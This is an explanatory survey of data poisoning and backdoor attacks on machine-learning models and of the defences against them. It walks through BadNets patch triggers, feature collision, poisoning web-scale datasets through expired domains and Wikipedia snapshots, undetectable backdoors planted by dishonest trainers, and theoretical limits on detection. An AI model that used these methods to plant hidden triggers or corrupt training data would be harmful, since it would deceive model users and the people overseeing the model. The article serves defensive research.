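# Robust architectures and added defences against data poisoning and backdoors

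## What are data poisoning and backdoor attacks, and at which points can they be stopped?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Training a machine-learning classifier means adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Anyone who can change some of those examples can therefore influence the weights without touching the model. Some attackers want the model to do worse at everything, while others want a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the earliest backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017.

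Defenders can choose a network design that resists bad data under ordinary training (built-in robustness), or add a separate procedure that filters the data, changes the training, repairs the model or screens its inputs.

### Kinds of attack

Early attacks aimed to reduce a model's accuracy. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Label flipping is simpler because the attacker changes only the labels of the examples. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped 20% of the labels on 8,000 handwritten digits. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier,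 fell from 90.05% to 83%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees, fell by less than one percentage point.

Targeted poisoning aims at particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the attacker wants one specific photo of a dog to come out as a cat, and suppose someone else does the labelling. The attacker then needs a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a human. The original recipe for this, feature collision, starts from real cat photos. For each cat photo $x_b$ the attacker looks for the image $x$ that minimises

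$$\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the dog photo and $f$ turns an image into the internal features on which the network bases its decision. The left-hand term pulls the poisoned image towards the dog in feature space. The right-hand term keeps it looking like the cat, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A network that trains on enough of these images learns that the region around the dog photo belongs to cats. The attacker has to guess $f$, though, and Goldblum and colleagues report that feature collision becomes brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

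A backdoor attacker acts twice, planting the response during training and presenting the trigger at test time. The second step makes backdoors easy to confuse with evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training data and model untouched and searches for a small change to an input that causes the model to make a mistake. A backdoor attacker does not have to search, because they chose the mistake and its trigger in advance.

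### A patch attack on CIFAR-10, with numbers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that researchers still use to test defences. *TARE* (2026) uses it at a 5% poisoning rate, meaning the attacker has altered 5% of the training examples. Researchers usually run these tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

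At a rate of 5%, the attacker picks 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and adds a trigger to each one. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022), the trigger is a 3×3 black-and-white patch that covers nine of the image's 1,024 pixels. If a mask $m$ equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, the poisoned image takes its pixels from the patch where $m=1$ and from the original where $m=0$. The attacker then relabels all 2,500 images as the target class, say aeroplane. The training set has ten equal classes, so it contains 5,000 real aeroplanes. If the 2,500 poisoned images come from the other nine classes, a third of the images labelled aeroplane are now poisoned, even though the overall rate is only 5%.

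Training then proceeds as usual, minimising the total error over honest and poisoned images alike. The model can easily reduce this error by learning to link the patch to the attacker's label, because the patch looks the same in every poisoned image and always appears with that label, whereas the frogs and trucks underneath it suggest other labels. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their own digit classifier, whose first layer had filters apparently dedicated to recognising the trigger.

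Researchers measure the outcome with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label, normally excluding images that belong to the target class, because the model should give those that label anyway. For this attack at a 5% poisoning rate, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 92.35% and an attack success rate of 89.52% on PreAct-ResNet-18, a common image network. Of the 9,000 test images that show something other than an aeroplane, the model labels about 8,060 as aeroplanes once they carry the patch. At a 10% poisoning rate, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a higher attack success rate of 95.03%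 and a lower clean accuracy of 91.32%.

An honestly trained network of the same design scores 93.65% in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for these attacks and defences. The backdoor therefore costs about 1.3 points, or 130 test images in 10,000. A user who expected 93.65% might notice, but slightly worse training settings would explain the gap just as well. Sometimes there is hardly a gap at all. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports 81.4% for a network without an attack and 81.2% for one with the patch backdoor; once the trigger appears, the honest network still gets 77.8% right and the backdoored one 10.1%, which on ten classes is guessing. (Those are the best results out of 50 attempts per attack, as an attacker would choose them.)

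A user can't tell from high clean accuracy whether a model has a backdoor. The user's validation images don't contain the trigger and so never activate the planted response, which means the attack success rate could be anywhere from zero to 100% at the same clean accuracy. The attacker also wants clean accuracy to be high, because the user would otherwise reject the model. Measuring the attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but the user can't do this without the trigger.

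Resistance to crude poisoning does not carry over to backdoors either. When Khan and Abusager stamped a white square on as few as 5% of the training images, the attack success rate reached 100% on the same random forest and digits that had withstood flipped labels. These are small experiments with classical models and a single random seed, but the result is a reason not to call a design "robust" without naming the attack.

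Comparisons between papers also need care. *TARE* tested the same repair, fine-tuning, on patch backdoors in two experimental set-ups, its own and that of *BackdoorBench*. After the repair, the attacks still succeeded 37% of the time in one set-up and 1.5% in the other. The poisoning rate also has two meanings. In a clean-label backdoor the attacker can only stamp images that already belong to the target class, so *Checkerboard* (2026) reports the rate both for the whole training set and for that class. Stamping 500 aeroplanes would poison 1% of CIFAR-10 but 10% of its aeroplanes. Rates in the literature run far below 5%. The attacks in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) use between 25 and 1,500 images of CIFAR-10.

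### Graphs and skip connections

Image classifiers treat each example separately. A graph neural network (GNN) does not. Take a citation network, where the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, each node's features are counts of the words in the paper, and the task is to name each paper's field. In every layer of the GNN, each node collects the current feature vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own by some aggregation rule such as a sum, a mean or a median, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a non-linear function:

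$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(W^{(l)}\,\mathrm{AGG}\{h_u^{(l)}:u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\}\right).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is node $v$'s vector at layer $l$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. Researchers call this message passing. After two layers, a node's vector depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after three layers, on nodes one step further out.

In a graph, an attacker can also alter the nodes' features and the edges between them. Feature poisoning changes the vectors of some nodes. Edge poisoning adds or deletes connections, and it can make the prediction wrong for a node whose own features are unchanged. Suppose the vectors that a node combines hold the values 1, 2 and 3 for some feature, and the attacker adds an edge to a node with the value 94. The mean rises from 2 to 25, while the median rises only from 2 to 2.5. A backdoor trigger on a graph is typically a small subgraph that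 the attacker attaches to the target node or graph.

A skip connection carries a layer's input past that layer and adds it to the output. If the layer computes $F(x)$, the network passes on $x+F(x)$. The layer then only has to learn a correction to its input, and during training the error signal can bypass $F$ on its way back, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. The ResNet family, including the PreAct-ResNet-18 above, consists largely of blocks with skip connections. GNNs use them too, often to stop repeated aggregation from diluting a node's own features.

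### How poison gets into real datasets

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that an attacker could do so cheaply. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain can serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset later. They estimated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of another dataset, COYO-700M.

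The buyer cannot change the captions, but the attack can still work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack changed the classification of the chosen image 60% of the time. They also examined Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, but noted that edit limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below that.

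They searched for signs that anyone had used the domain trick on two of the datasets and found none. Evidence of attacks since then is suggestive at best. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a coordinated attempt by the pro-Russian Pravda network to get AI models to repeat its propaganda, and follow-up research in which popular chatbots cited the network's domains. But a chatbot with web search can cite a site that was never in its training data, so these citations do not prove poisoning. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* documents a wish to do harm, but no actual harm. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* describes a working tool, Nightshade, a 2023 program from researchers in Chicago that lets artists alter their pictures imperceptibly so that a model trained on them confuses dogs with cats. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data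 poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models. Means and motive both exist, but a confirmed case of damage to a deployed model would be much stronger evidence.

### From data collection to deployment

A defender can act at five points on the way from raw data to a working system.

| Point | What the defender does | What it requires |
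|---|---|---|
| Data | Verifies, filters or relabels examples | Access to the training data, and retraining if the poison turns up late |
| Architecture | Chooses a design on which poisoned examples have less effect | A say in the design before training |
| Training procedure | Limits what a few examples can do to the weights | Control of training, often at extra computing cost |
| Finished weights | Looks for a backdoor, then prunes or fine-tunes | The weights and, for many methods, a small trusted clean set |
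| Incoming inputs | Rejects or cleans inputs that seem to carry a trigger | Access to live inputs, and speed |

Which of these five points are available depends on who trains the model. Guo and colleagues distinguish an attacker who only contributes data from one who runs the whole training, as a dishonest cloud provider might. All five points are available against the first. Against the second, the user has only the finished weights and the incoming inputs, and sometimes not even the weights, if the provider allows only queries. A user facing a dishonest trainer may still dictate the architecture, as in the original scenario of Gu and colleagues, but this helps little when the trainer can set the weights by hand. An architecture from an untrusted source can itself contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes a model with such a backdoor that had 80.2% accuracy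 on clean inputs and 10% on inputs with the trigger.

Each requirement has a drawback. At the data stage, Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed since it was listed. Six datasets now publish these hashes. This stops the domain attack completely, but it also discards harmless images that websites have resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

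During training, a defender can use methods from differential privacy, which limit the effect of any single example on the finished model. Goldblum and colleagues note that this also gives some resistance to poisoning. Repairing the weights after training avoids a full retraining, but the fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* need clean data equal to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, as many as the attacker poisoned in the example above, and they must come from a source the attacker could not reach. Some pruning methods need no data. Input screening requires no change to training, but it runs on every input for as long as the system is in use, and in a car it must finish before the car passes the stop sign.

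### Adaptive attacks and certificates

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. For example, a perceptual hash tolerates minor visual changes, so it would accept resized pictures that a cryptographic hash rejects. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it, because an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes the check. Defences at every other point face the same problem. If a defence has been tested only against attacks that predate it, its results are probably too optimistic, because none of those attacks was designed to get around it.

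A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as ten altered training examples or five added graph edges, can change a given prediction. The proof covers adaptive attacks and attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the budget and make only the kind of change it counts, so defenders don't have to guess what the attacker will try. A wrong prediction can also have a certificate, so researchers report two figures. If 80 of 100 test inputs have certificates and the model classifies 70 of those 80 correctly, the certified ratio is 80% and the certified accuracy is 70%. The other 20 inputs are not necessarily vulnerable, since the proof method may be too weak to cover them.

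## What counts as built-in robustness, and can any architecture be immune?

Whether a method's resistance to poisoned data is built in or added can usually be decided by asking four questions. Does the resistance survive ordinary training on the poisoned data? Does it work without a trusted clean set? Does it avoid judging which examples or weights are bad? Is it still part of the network when the network is in use? For pruning a finished model with the help of clean images, the answer to all four is no, so it is clearly an added defence, but other methods are harder to classify.

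| Method | Ordinary training | No clean set needed | No judging of examples or weights | Part of the deployed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median aggregation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity-based edge weighting | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Partition voting | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removable branch | Partly | Usually | No | No |
| Differentially private training | No | Yes | Yes | No |

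Median aggregation in a GNN meets every criterion for built-in robustness, and similarity-based edge weighting nearly does. With this weighting, the GNN scales each neighbour's contribution by how closely the two nodes' features match, so an edge that an attacker adds between two unrelated papers in a citation graph has little influence. But giving an edge a low weight involves a judgement about the data, and the same calculation would count as a filter if the defender ran it before training and deleted the low-scoring edges.

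Partition voting trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes their majority vote. It doesn't label any data or model as suspect, but the defender has to split the data and keep many models running. A removable branch is a small extra path meant to absorb the backdoor. It is part of the architecture during training and is discarded afterwards, which amounts to judging its weights to be compromised. Differentially private training changes only the training procedure, not the architecture. It can even help an attacker. Goldblum and colleagues point out that in federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own devices, a malicious user can manipulate an update before the privacy step, which then masks the manipulation.

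### A backdoor in two features

Whether any design could pass the test against every attack is a theoretical question, and a very small example shows most of the answer. Suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a linear classifier answers "positive" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is above zero. In the clean data, $x_2$ is always 0 and the label is the sign of $x_1$. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(1,-10)$ both classify all of these data correctly, because the second weight is always multiplied by 0. They disagree on the input $(1,1)$, which never occurs in the clean data. The weights $(1,0)$ give it a score of 1, and $(1,-10)$ give it $-9$.

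An attacker can steer training towards the weights $(1,-10)$ by taking some positive examples at $(1,0)$, moving them to $(1,1)$ and labelling them negative. The weights $(1,0)$ misclassify all the poisoned examples, while $(1,-10)$ misclassify none, so a learner that minimises its training error will learn something like $(1,-10)$. The two models have the same clean accuracy.

A defender could remove $x_2$ from the model. The poisoned examples then look like ordinary positive examples with the wrong label, and the clean examples outnumber them and determine what the model learns. Removing $x_2$ doesn't reduce accuracy if it is always 0 in real inputs. But suppose 4% of real inputs have $x_2=1$, and these are truly negative whatever the value of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is positive for half of them, the model without $x_2$ gets that half wrong and loses two points of accuracy, while the weights $(1,-10)$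 would have classified them correctly.

Sometimes a single poisoned example is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for a learner that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max(0,\,1-y_i\,w^\top x_i),$$

which penalises large weights as well as examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. In the two-feature case, the attacker adds one example at $(0,r)$ with the label $-1$. The clean data involve only $w_1$ and the poisoned example involves only $w_2$, so the learner in effect solves two separate problems. It sets $w_1$ exactly where honest training would have put it. As long as $r$ is at least $1/\sqrt C$, it sets $w_2$ to $-1/r$, just enough to satisfy the poisoned example. At test time the attacker adds a large multiple of $(0,r)$ to any input, and the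 answer becomes negative.

Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused. The attacker can instead pick a direction at random, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to every clean example, and make the poisoned example long enough to outweigh the remaining overlap. For $n$ clean examples of length at most $R$, whose cosine with the trigger is at most $\tau$, Peinemann and colleagues require

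$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples of length at most 1, $\tau=0.1$ and $C=1$, this comes to about 1,000. Even a crude outlier check would catch a poisoned example a thousand times as long as any clean one. Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection, but they found that on real datasets the attack worked with far shorter examples than the formula requires. They also extended the proof to networks with several layers, for an attacker who knows how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned example.

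### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned the idea of an unused direction into a general measure. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that a model can represent, $h^*$ the true classifier and $\mathcal D$ the distribution of clean inputs. Look for non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

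$$\hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. This is the number of irrelevant groups of inputs that the model could label in any way while still labelling clean data correctly. A backdoor that uses only this spare capacity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data. In the two-feature example, the capacity is at least 1 because the model can give the triggered inputs either label. For a linear classifier with $d$ features whose clean data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d-s$.

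Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that a permitted trigger can produce. They assume that the trigger leaves the true label unchanged, that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ labels all clean data correctly, and that the learner picks a classifier with the lowest training error. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows with the complexity of $\mathcal H$ and the desired success rate, but not with the amount of clean data, so collecting more clean data lowers the poisoning rate without stopping the attack. If the capacity is $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

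Some problems have a capacity of zero, such as linear classification, with a boundary through the origin, of data that fill a convex region. Suppose the clean inputs in the two-feature example were spread evenly over the square from $-1$ to $1$ on both axes, with the sign of $x_1$ still the true label. To flip its prediction at $(1,1)$, the classifier needs a $w_2$ below $-w_1$, and the tilted boundary then misclassifies at least a quarter of the clean data. The same architecture is immune on this dataset but vulnerable on the one where $x_2$ is always 0, so immunity depends on both the model and the data.

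Clean data that fill the whole input space don't protect a model that is too flexible. Manoj and Blum give the example of a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch between positive and negative up to $d$ times, when the true labels switch only $s$ times. Two spare switches let it mislabel a sliver so thin that clean inputs never land in it, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. If the true labels switch twice and the model allows ten switches, the attacker has room for four backdoors.

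A model just large enough for its task might be safer, but nobody knows how large that is for photographs or text, and modern networks have capacity to spare. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of models that rely on the wrong cues, gives a related reason to be wary of oversized models: they can memorise the training examples that lack the misleading cue and never learn the relevant features properly. Even a capacity of zero excludes only backdoors that leave clean accuracy fully intact. The patch attack on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss an attacker may accept.

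Limiting the size of the weights can also help. Let $\gamma$ be the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from every clean example, and suppose the learner may use only weights of length at most $1/\gamma$. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is no larger than $\gamma$ and there is enough clean and poisoned data, no permitted weights can satisfy both kinds of example. In the two-feature example, with clean inputs at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the limit is 1. Keeping those inputs at the required distance takes $w_1=1$, which already reaches the limit, while the poisoned $(1,1)$ would need $w_2\le-2$. Training therefore cannot remove all the error, and the defender can take what remains as a sign that something is wrong. The guarantee does not cover larger triggers, because they need less weight to work.

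### Filtering and robust learning

The question about judging examples does not separate the methods in the table well, and another result of Manoj and Blum helps to explain why. They define the robust loss of a classifier as the share of examples it gets wrong under at least one permitted trigger, and they compare two tasks. In filtering, the defender removes enough poison from the training set that minimising the robust loss on the rest gives a good classifier. In robust generalisation, the defender only has to produce a classifier with low robust loss on new data, by any means.

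Filtering out poisoned data and generalising robustly are nearly equivalent tasks. A defender who can filter out the poison can then generalise robustly by training on the remaining data. The two-feature example makes it plausible that a robust classifier also lets the defender filter. A classifier that ignores $x_2$ labels the poisoned $(1,1)$ positive, while the attacker's label for it is negative. Disagreements between the robust classifier and the training labels therefore indicate which examples are poisoned.

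The proof assumes a poisoning rate of at most a third when going from filtering to robust learning. In the reverse direction, the limit is a sixth, and the learner must tolerate twice the poisoning rate that the filter faces. The defender must also know the full set of permitted triggers. The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only when the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for linear classifiers with suitable sets of triggers but may be intractable in other cases.

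Under these conditions, anyone with an architecture that ignored every permitted trigger could use it to build a filter for poisoned data. Built-in robustness and data cleaning then differ mainly in whether the defender lists suspect training examples, and much less in what they achieve.

Manoj and Blum tried the idea on handwritten digits with adversarial training, in which the learner trains against the worst permitted change to each image. The robust loss on the training set rose with the share of poisoned data, and the classifiers with a low robust loss in training also had a low robust loss on test images. A robust loss that stays high during training could therefore be a sign of poisoning. They left open how well this works in deep learning generally.

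### Triggers and natural features

All of this requires the defender to know which changes to an input should not change its label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody knows this for images, and that without assumptions about the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

They support the claim with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is rare but possible, and it isn't clear that a detector should flag it. In another example, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of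 something else was enough to make the model predict that class. Antlers have a similar effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports many more cases, including patches that work like planted triggers on downloaded networks with clean training data.

The 4% of real inputs with $x_2=1$ are another example of this. Whether the weights $(1,-10)$ are a backdoor or knowledge depends on whether $x_2$ means anything, and the training set may look the same in both cases. What counts as relevant can even depend on what the user wants. In a standard test of misleading cues, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it often relies on the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that this is a mistake if the task is to recognise the bird but correct if the task is to recognise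 its habitat. The survey classes data poisoning as one of several ways misleading correlations enter a dataset, differing from careless collection mainly in being deliberate.

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every defence needs an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Outlier detection assumes that poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the network's internal features. Some searches for triggers assume that the trigger is small, and fail when it is a hat. Some defences assume that training on poisoned examples does not help the model on clean ones, which clean-label attacks can violate. Partition voting assumes that the features needed for good accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can alter.

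Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when training includes one more such example. An attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection also weakens the attack. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so there would be little reason to single out the planted one. They tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each version, most of them on random halves of the data. In seven versions, their estimates of strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and half the dataset already contained so many triggers that one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's estimated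 strength fell to nearly zero. Training on 30% of the data instead restored the separation. The assumption held up well, but the defender had to choose the right sample size, and few defenders can train 100,000 networks.

Architectures also rest on assumptions, which the designer fixes before seeing the data. Median aggregation relies on honest neighbours outnumbering planted ones. Similarity-based weighting relies on connected nodes being alike, so it discards useful information in a network where honest links often join unlike nodes. Dropping $x_2$ relies on $x_2$ being irrelevant. Many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples. A design that cannot learn from so few will miss these features, but one that can learn any rare feature from a handful of examples can also learn a trigger that way. No architecture can avoid both problems on all data, though one that suits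 its task may come close.

### Limits on detection

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on detecting poisoned training data. A coin toss decides whether the training data are clean or partly poisoned, and the detector has to say which. The task is easier than in practice because the detector sees the training data and knows the clean distribution perfectly. Even then, if the inputs can take infinitely many values, for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than guessing.

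For a finite number $|\mathcal X|$ of possible inputs, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples before an error rate of $\alpha$ is possible against every attack, where $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. An image of the size used in CIFAR-10 can take $256^{3072}$ values, so the required number of training images has more than 3,600 digits. Of the standard datasets that Pichler and colleagues checked, only the smallest tables of categories came within reach.

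This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific settings. When $\beta=0$, clean and poisoned examples never coincide and the obstacle disappears, as in the two-feature example, where anyone who knows that $x_2$ should be 0 will spot the poison. A trigger that never appears in clean data does not reduce clean accuracy, but it is visible to a defender who knows the data well. Making the trigger blend in with the data makes it harder to detect, but may interfere with what the model learns about them.

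*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) takes a less demanding approach, requiring the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger rather than only the worst one. Defence is then exactly as hard as learning if computing time is unlimited. When time is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, except that it is impossible for families of functions rich enough for obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell what it does. As in Manoj and Blum's account, greater flexibility favours the attacker.

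A dishonest trainer is harder to defend against than a dishonest contributor of data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how such a trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but contains a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. The trainer can do this by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if the user verifies that the training algorithm ran as prescribed.

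### How the learning of features changes the price

Memorization capacity gives a yes or no answer. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, ask how strong the trigger has to be, and find that this depends on whether the model learns its own features. They study a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c,$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of a curved response along the direction $u$. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a trigger of strength $\alpha$, now a length instead of an error rate, and flips the labels.

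Without the curved term the model is linear, and the poison tilts its weights in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the direction of the tilt, so its score moves by about $\pi\alpha^2$. With the curved term and $u$ aligned to the trigger, the poison creates a curvature proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The triggered input enters this term squared, so its score moves by about $\pi\alpha^4$. To get the same success rate with a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the learned feature. In both cases clean accuracy falls in proportion to $\pi^2$, which is negligible at low poisoning rates.

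On a task based on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. To compare results with their theory, Seddik and Seddik drew the data from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the images, which favours the theory because it assumes such distributions. They also set $u$ to the best direction for the attacker, although training by gradient descent reached only 60% to 95% of the maximum alignment. A separate test is more persuasive. On synthetic data and three sets of images, attacking a neural network took a weaker trigger when the network could learn its features than when they were frozen. Freezing the features therefore makes the attack harder, but it also gives up feature learning, the ability that makes neural networks useful, and an attacker can still compensate with a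 stronger trigger or more poison.

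## Do skip connections, attention and other components make backdoors easier to learn?

Image networks differ mainly in how they combine information from different parts of a picture. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so in its early layers each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and combines them by self-attention, which calculates for each image how strongly each patch should influence the others. ResMLP also combines patches, but its weights are the same for every image after training. A trigger in one corner might therefore have more effect in a ViT than in ResMLP, because only the ViT can give that corner a very large weight in response to a particular image.

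### Transformers, convolutional networks and ResMLP

Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, compared seven published networks on ImageNet under three attacks. BadNets adds a visible patch and changes the label. The hidden-trigger attack, a form of feature collision, alters the poisoned images so that their internal features resemble those of images from another class with the trigger on them, so the trigger never appears in the training data. WaNet warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice and changes the label.

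In each run, the attacker added 600 poisoned images, 0.05% of the training set, to make the network misclassify one class as another, such as an electric locomotive as a tiger beetle. The attack success rates below are averages over ten such pairs of classes. Clean accuracy is the unpoisoned network's accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Design | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average success |
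|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP | Constant patch weights | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ResNet50 | Convolution, skip connections | 73.9 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| PatchConv | Convolution, attention at the end | 82.1 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet18 | Convolution, skip connections | 66.7 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| VGG16 | Convolution, no skip connections | 71.6 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
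| ViT-Base | Self-attention | 79.1 | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | Self-attention, extra class layers | 82.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |

Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust design and ResMLP the most robust, but CaiT, also a transformer, has a slightly higher average attack success rate than ViT, and VGG16 and ResNet18 both resisted WaNet better than ResMLP did. The gap between ViT and the convolutional networks still looks real. In the hidden-trigger results in the supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, ViT-Base was easier to attack than ResNet50 on nine of the ten class pairs and level with it on the tenth. The attack's success rate also depended heavily on the choice of classes, ranging from 6% to 60% on ResNet50 alone.

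These networks also differ in clean accuracy, pretraining and model size, so the table does not isolate the effect of architecture. CaiT and PatchConv are one fairly well-matched pair. They have almost the same clean accuracy, and Subramanya and colleagues count both among the transformers, which they say share a training framework. CaiT uses attention throughout, while PatchConv uses it only to summarise the final features. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time on CaiT and 40% on PatchConv.

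The experiment also froze each network and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This is realistic, since many users adapt downloaded networks this way. But it tests whether features learned from clean images respond to the trigger, and gives little evidence about what a network would learn from poisoned data if all its weights could change. Subramanya and colleagues also used BadNets to test networks trained from scratch on poisoned data. ViT-Small gave the attacker's label 98.4% of the time and ResMLP 89.2%, a gap of nine points, compared with 42 when the features were frozen. Higher rates would be expected here given Seddik and Seddik's result that learned features help the attacker, and at 89% ResMLP is still vulnerable.

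To test attention more directly, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with ResMLP's constant mixing and changed nothing else. They trained both versions on ImageNet from scratch, then ran the usual attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 50.9% to 37.4%, so attention probably accounts for part of the difference. However, clean accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%, and a network that is worse at recognising objects may be worse at recognising triggers for the same reason.

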